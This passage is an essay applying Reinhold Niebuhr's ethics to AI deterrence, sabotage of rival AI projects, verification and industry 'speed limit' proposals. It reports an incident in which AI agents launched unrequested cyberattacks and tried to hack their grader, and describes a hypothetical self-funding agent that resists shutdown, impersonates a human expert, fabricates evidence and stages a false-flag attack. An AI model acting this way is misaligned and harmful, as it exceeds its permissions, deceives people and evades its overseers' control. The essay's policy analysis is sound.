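Sabotage, the smaller wrong, is also easier to commit. Leaders have strong reasons never to carry out a nuclear threat, but they might order sabotage every few months, and a hundred cyberattacks at that level of risk would be about as dangerous as the missile strike. Leo expects something like this from military AI, which he thinks will lower "the threshold for resorting to violence". Niebuhr distinguished avoidable from unavoidable guilt, and a government could not call the harm from its sabotage unavoidable if it could have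 stopped the project by negotiating or by waiting for better evidence.

Sabotage comes before the harm it is meant to stop, so it is closer to the preventive war Niebuhr opposed than to the retaliation he accepted. MAIM's supporters could describe sabotage as defense, which is how General Orvil Anderson described his proposed first strike on Soviet forces.

Sabotage does have a different aim from the war Niebuhr feared. Anderson wanted to destroy Soviet power, whereas a saboteur may want only a year's delay. Niebuhr valued time and asked Americans to wait, because hostile systems can decay or change. That advice makes sense only if a country can survive the wait. If the first superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone permanently, a government could not wait for "the long run of history".

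Many analysts doubt that an AI lead would be so decisive. In *AI and Grand Strategy*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue that China's pursuit of AI dominance is "not an existential threat". They think nuclear deterrence will keep the United States secure and that several centers of AI power will coexist for decades. If they are right, Niebuhr's case for patience holds for AI too, and there is little reason to threaten sabotage. Amodei's fear that AI could locate missile submarines is the main reason to doubt them.

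### Does the lead create the danger?

Seeking a decisive lead in AI for protection gives a rival reason to attack before the lead is complete. This fits Niebuhr's warning about security turning into insecurity. It also meets his stricter test for irony, because the effort to be safe would itself cause the danger.

But irony in Niebuhr's sense also requires that people not notice what they are doing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have publicly warned that a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage. An official who has read them and still wants the lead, because he thinks falling behind would be worse, has made a tragic choice. Officials are in an ironic position if they think a rival could fear American dominance only out of malice.

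A lead can also make agreements harder to reach. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines a treaty under which the United States and China warn each other before training very large AI systems. Both would want this if neither expected a small lead to last, since each would rather avoid a nasty surprise than be able to surprise the other. But a country that expected its lead to become permanent would not want to warn its rival. The rival would then lose a treaty that might have reassured it, just when it was most afraid.

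### Where AI differs from the bomb

Unlike atomic bombs, AI agents can choose their own targets. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. They also tried to break into the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

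A company that lost control of its AI because it was too sure of its own methods would be a clearer case of irony than the United States with its bomb, since the failure would come directly from a defect in the company's wisdom. Deterrence can prevent this kind of accident only by discouraging people from building the system.

AI could also draw two nuclear powers into a crisis without belonging to either. Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, starts from an old problem in nuclear strategy, in which a third party provokes a war or crisis between two nuclear-armed states because it expects to gain from it. Strategists usually assumed the third party would be a smaller state or a terrorist group. Panda suggests it could be an AI agent that earns money to pay for its own computing power, which would make it hard to shut down. The agent would not need access to nuclear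 weapons.

In one of Panda's scenarios, the agent poses online as a human expert on a country's missiles and builds a record of being right. During a crisis, it publishes false evidence that the country has moved its warheads to a forward base, and the rival's intelligence analysts believe it. In another, two nuclear powers are trying to regulate the computers the agent runs on, so it stages a cyberattack on one country and blames the other. Panda admits that people can dispute how plausible each scenario is, but he thinks the world is only getting closer to an agent of this kind.

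The second scenario is especially difficult for MAIM. Governments that expected sabotage from each other would naturally blame a rival for an attack on a data center, and might retaliate before they learned who was responsible. Threats would do little to restrain the agent itself, which has no cities or population to protect. If it runs on rented computers in many countries, there may be no single data center to attack.

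Private companies also have far more control over AI than they had over nuclear weapons. According to Lonergan and Jensen, Amazon invested $100 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025, Google $85 billion and Meta $72 billion, sums that far exceed most states' national security budgets. A company might cross another government's red line to please its investors, without its own government knowing. Niebuhr thought business people were slow to recognize economic power as power. That no longer fits AI executives well, since they constantly talk about the power of their technology, but many of them still trust themselves with it.

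The third difference is that AI has large peaceful benefits. Amodei believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A government that halts AI may therefore be giving up cures, which was not true of giving up some bombs. Niebuhr did not think splitting the atom was a sin, so he would be unlikely to condemn AI research as such. These benefits make restraint a greater sacrifice, but they also give the leading countries something to offer in return for it.

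### Why Niebuhr might favor AI deterrence

So far the comparison has mostly counted against AI deterrence, but Niebuhr's writings also support it. He accepted the nuclear threat for nearly all of the last two decades of his life, even though it was far crueler than a threat to disable computers. If a nation may threaten to destroy cities to protect its allies, it seems strange to forbid it from threatening a data center for the same purpose.

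He was also skeptical of the main alternative. In 1945 he objected that a ban on the bomb would be hard to inspect, unequal and easy to abandon in a war, and a worldwide halt to AI would face the same objections. Researchers already know how to train powerful systems, and the computers that run them also run ordinary businesses. Niebuhr accused supporters of world government of treating it as possible because they thought it necessary, and he might say the same of those who support a halt.

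Supporters of an AI lead can quote Niebuhr's 1951 call for a "preponderance" of strength, though he listed military strength last. The coalition Amodei proposed in 2024, which would share AI's benefits widely, comes closer to what Niebuhr meant than "global AI dominance" does.

MAIM may fit Niebuhr's views even better. A world in which no state can dominate through AI, because the others could stop it, resembles the coexistence he hoped for in 1959. It would not require states to trust each other or form a community.

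In *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI*, a response to Leo's encyclical, Albert (2026) agrees with the pope that humans must keep control of lethal decisions. But he thinks that if democracies gave up military AI, they would give unscrupulous enemies an advantage, and the vulnerable people the pope wants to protect would suffer as a result. Niebuhr made much the same argument about pacifists and Hitler.

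Albert also turns his uneasy conscience into specific limits, which Niebuhr rarely did. He wants Congress to fund military AI programs only if the Pentagon shows that they meet requirements for human control, testing, auditing and legal review, and to suspend funding for those that fail. He objects to a new American targeting doctrine that provides for systems in which AI starts an action and humans only monitor it. At the end he says he cannot "rest easy" in his conclusion. Readers may doubt the value of his unease, but they can check whether Congress adopts the limits he proposes.

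Albert defends using AI in war, though, which is different from threatening to sabotage someone else's AI. Niebuhr's acceptance of retaliation likewise doesn't easily extend to an attack made in advance. The texts support MAIM well as a balance of power, but much less as a justification for striking first. A Niebuhrian could reasonably favor keeping the ability to sabotage while setting a very high standard of evidence for using it.

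### Slowing down without stopping

Niebuhr rejected two escapes, which for AI would mean stopping its development or racing ahead with a clear conscience. Some people who build AI are now looking for a policy that avoids both.

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 28 July 2026) describes *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies. The statement later had 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It warns that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps every company and country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, so that the option would exist, but they did not ask for a slowdown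 itself. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the danger to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction".

Niebuhr would recognize the predicament of people who keep building what they fear because others would build it anyway. The statement does not mention guilt or call for its signatories to give up anything immediately. It is only a beginning if an admission is judged by whether it changes conduct.

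In September Amodei went further, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November he outlined legislation that would also require risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI. He calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He also rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because he thinks careful choices can make the risks very small. Nye made nearly the same point about nuclear war.

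The speed limit is a waiting period during which a company may not use a new model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If, hypothetically, such help cut the time between models from 240 days to 120, a 14-day wait would restore at most 14 of the 120 lost days, and a 90-day wait at most 90. The added delay could be shorter because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

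Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, a more substantial sacrifice for a company that had just sold shares to the public. Its voluntary steps resemble Niebuhr's 1946 proposal for a no-first-use pledge. Both plans rely on one party giving something up before its rivals do, and leave that party free to change its mind.

Critics have asked why Amodei should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic is winning it, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Niebuhr's remark that nations are judges in their own case applies to companies too. Amodei partly meets the objection by asking for outside evaluators and binding laws, and he concedes that Anthropic has "made many mistakes". But he also wants a slowdown that would preserve the American lead, from which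 his company has much to gain.

Washington has preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei's later proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

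### Checking that rivals comply

A slowdown that included China would need a way for each side to check on the other. Daley takes a lesson from the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so negotiators argued about how many suspicious tremors each side could inspect on the other's territory. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. They could not agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

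Neither three nor seven inspections a year would have given certainty. Suppose a country hid five secret tests among fifty suspicious tremors a year, and inspectors chose tremors at random. Three inspections would have a 28% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. Daley argues that choosing between three and seven was a political judgment about how much doubt each government could accept.

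AI is easier to inspect than underground nuclear tests in one respect, because large data centers are visible and use a lot of power. An agreement could require their owners to keep tamper-proof records, and chips might eventually be able to prove how much computing they had done without revealing its purpose. But access that reassures one side can also expose the other side's secrets and weak points, and under MAIM, a map of a rival's data centers would also identify targets for attack. Better AI increases this exposure, since inspectors could use it to learn more from the same records, and the inspected country would then want to show them less.

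Daley adds that verification cannot create an interest in restraint. Niebuhr similarly thought that a constitution could not create a world community. Yet the treaty of 1963 shows that two enemies without such a community, and with thousands of weapons aimed at each other, could still agree on something limited that both wanted. Amodei's plan would require more of China, which would have to accept second place in a slowdown that kept the American lead. Niebuhr made the same objection in 1945 to a ban that treated nations unequally. A shared fear of losing control of AI would be a better basis for an agreement, since that danger does not depend on who is ahead.

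The two governments have started with a smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House took steps to set up with China in September 2026. Using it would not require either country to open its data centers to inspection, but each would have to believe what the other reports.
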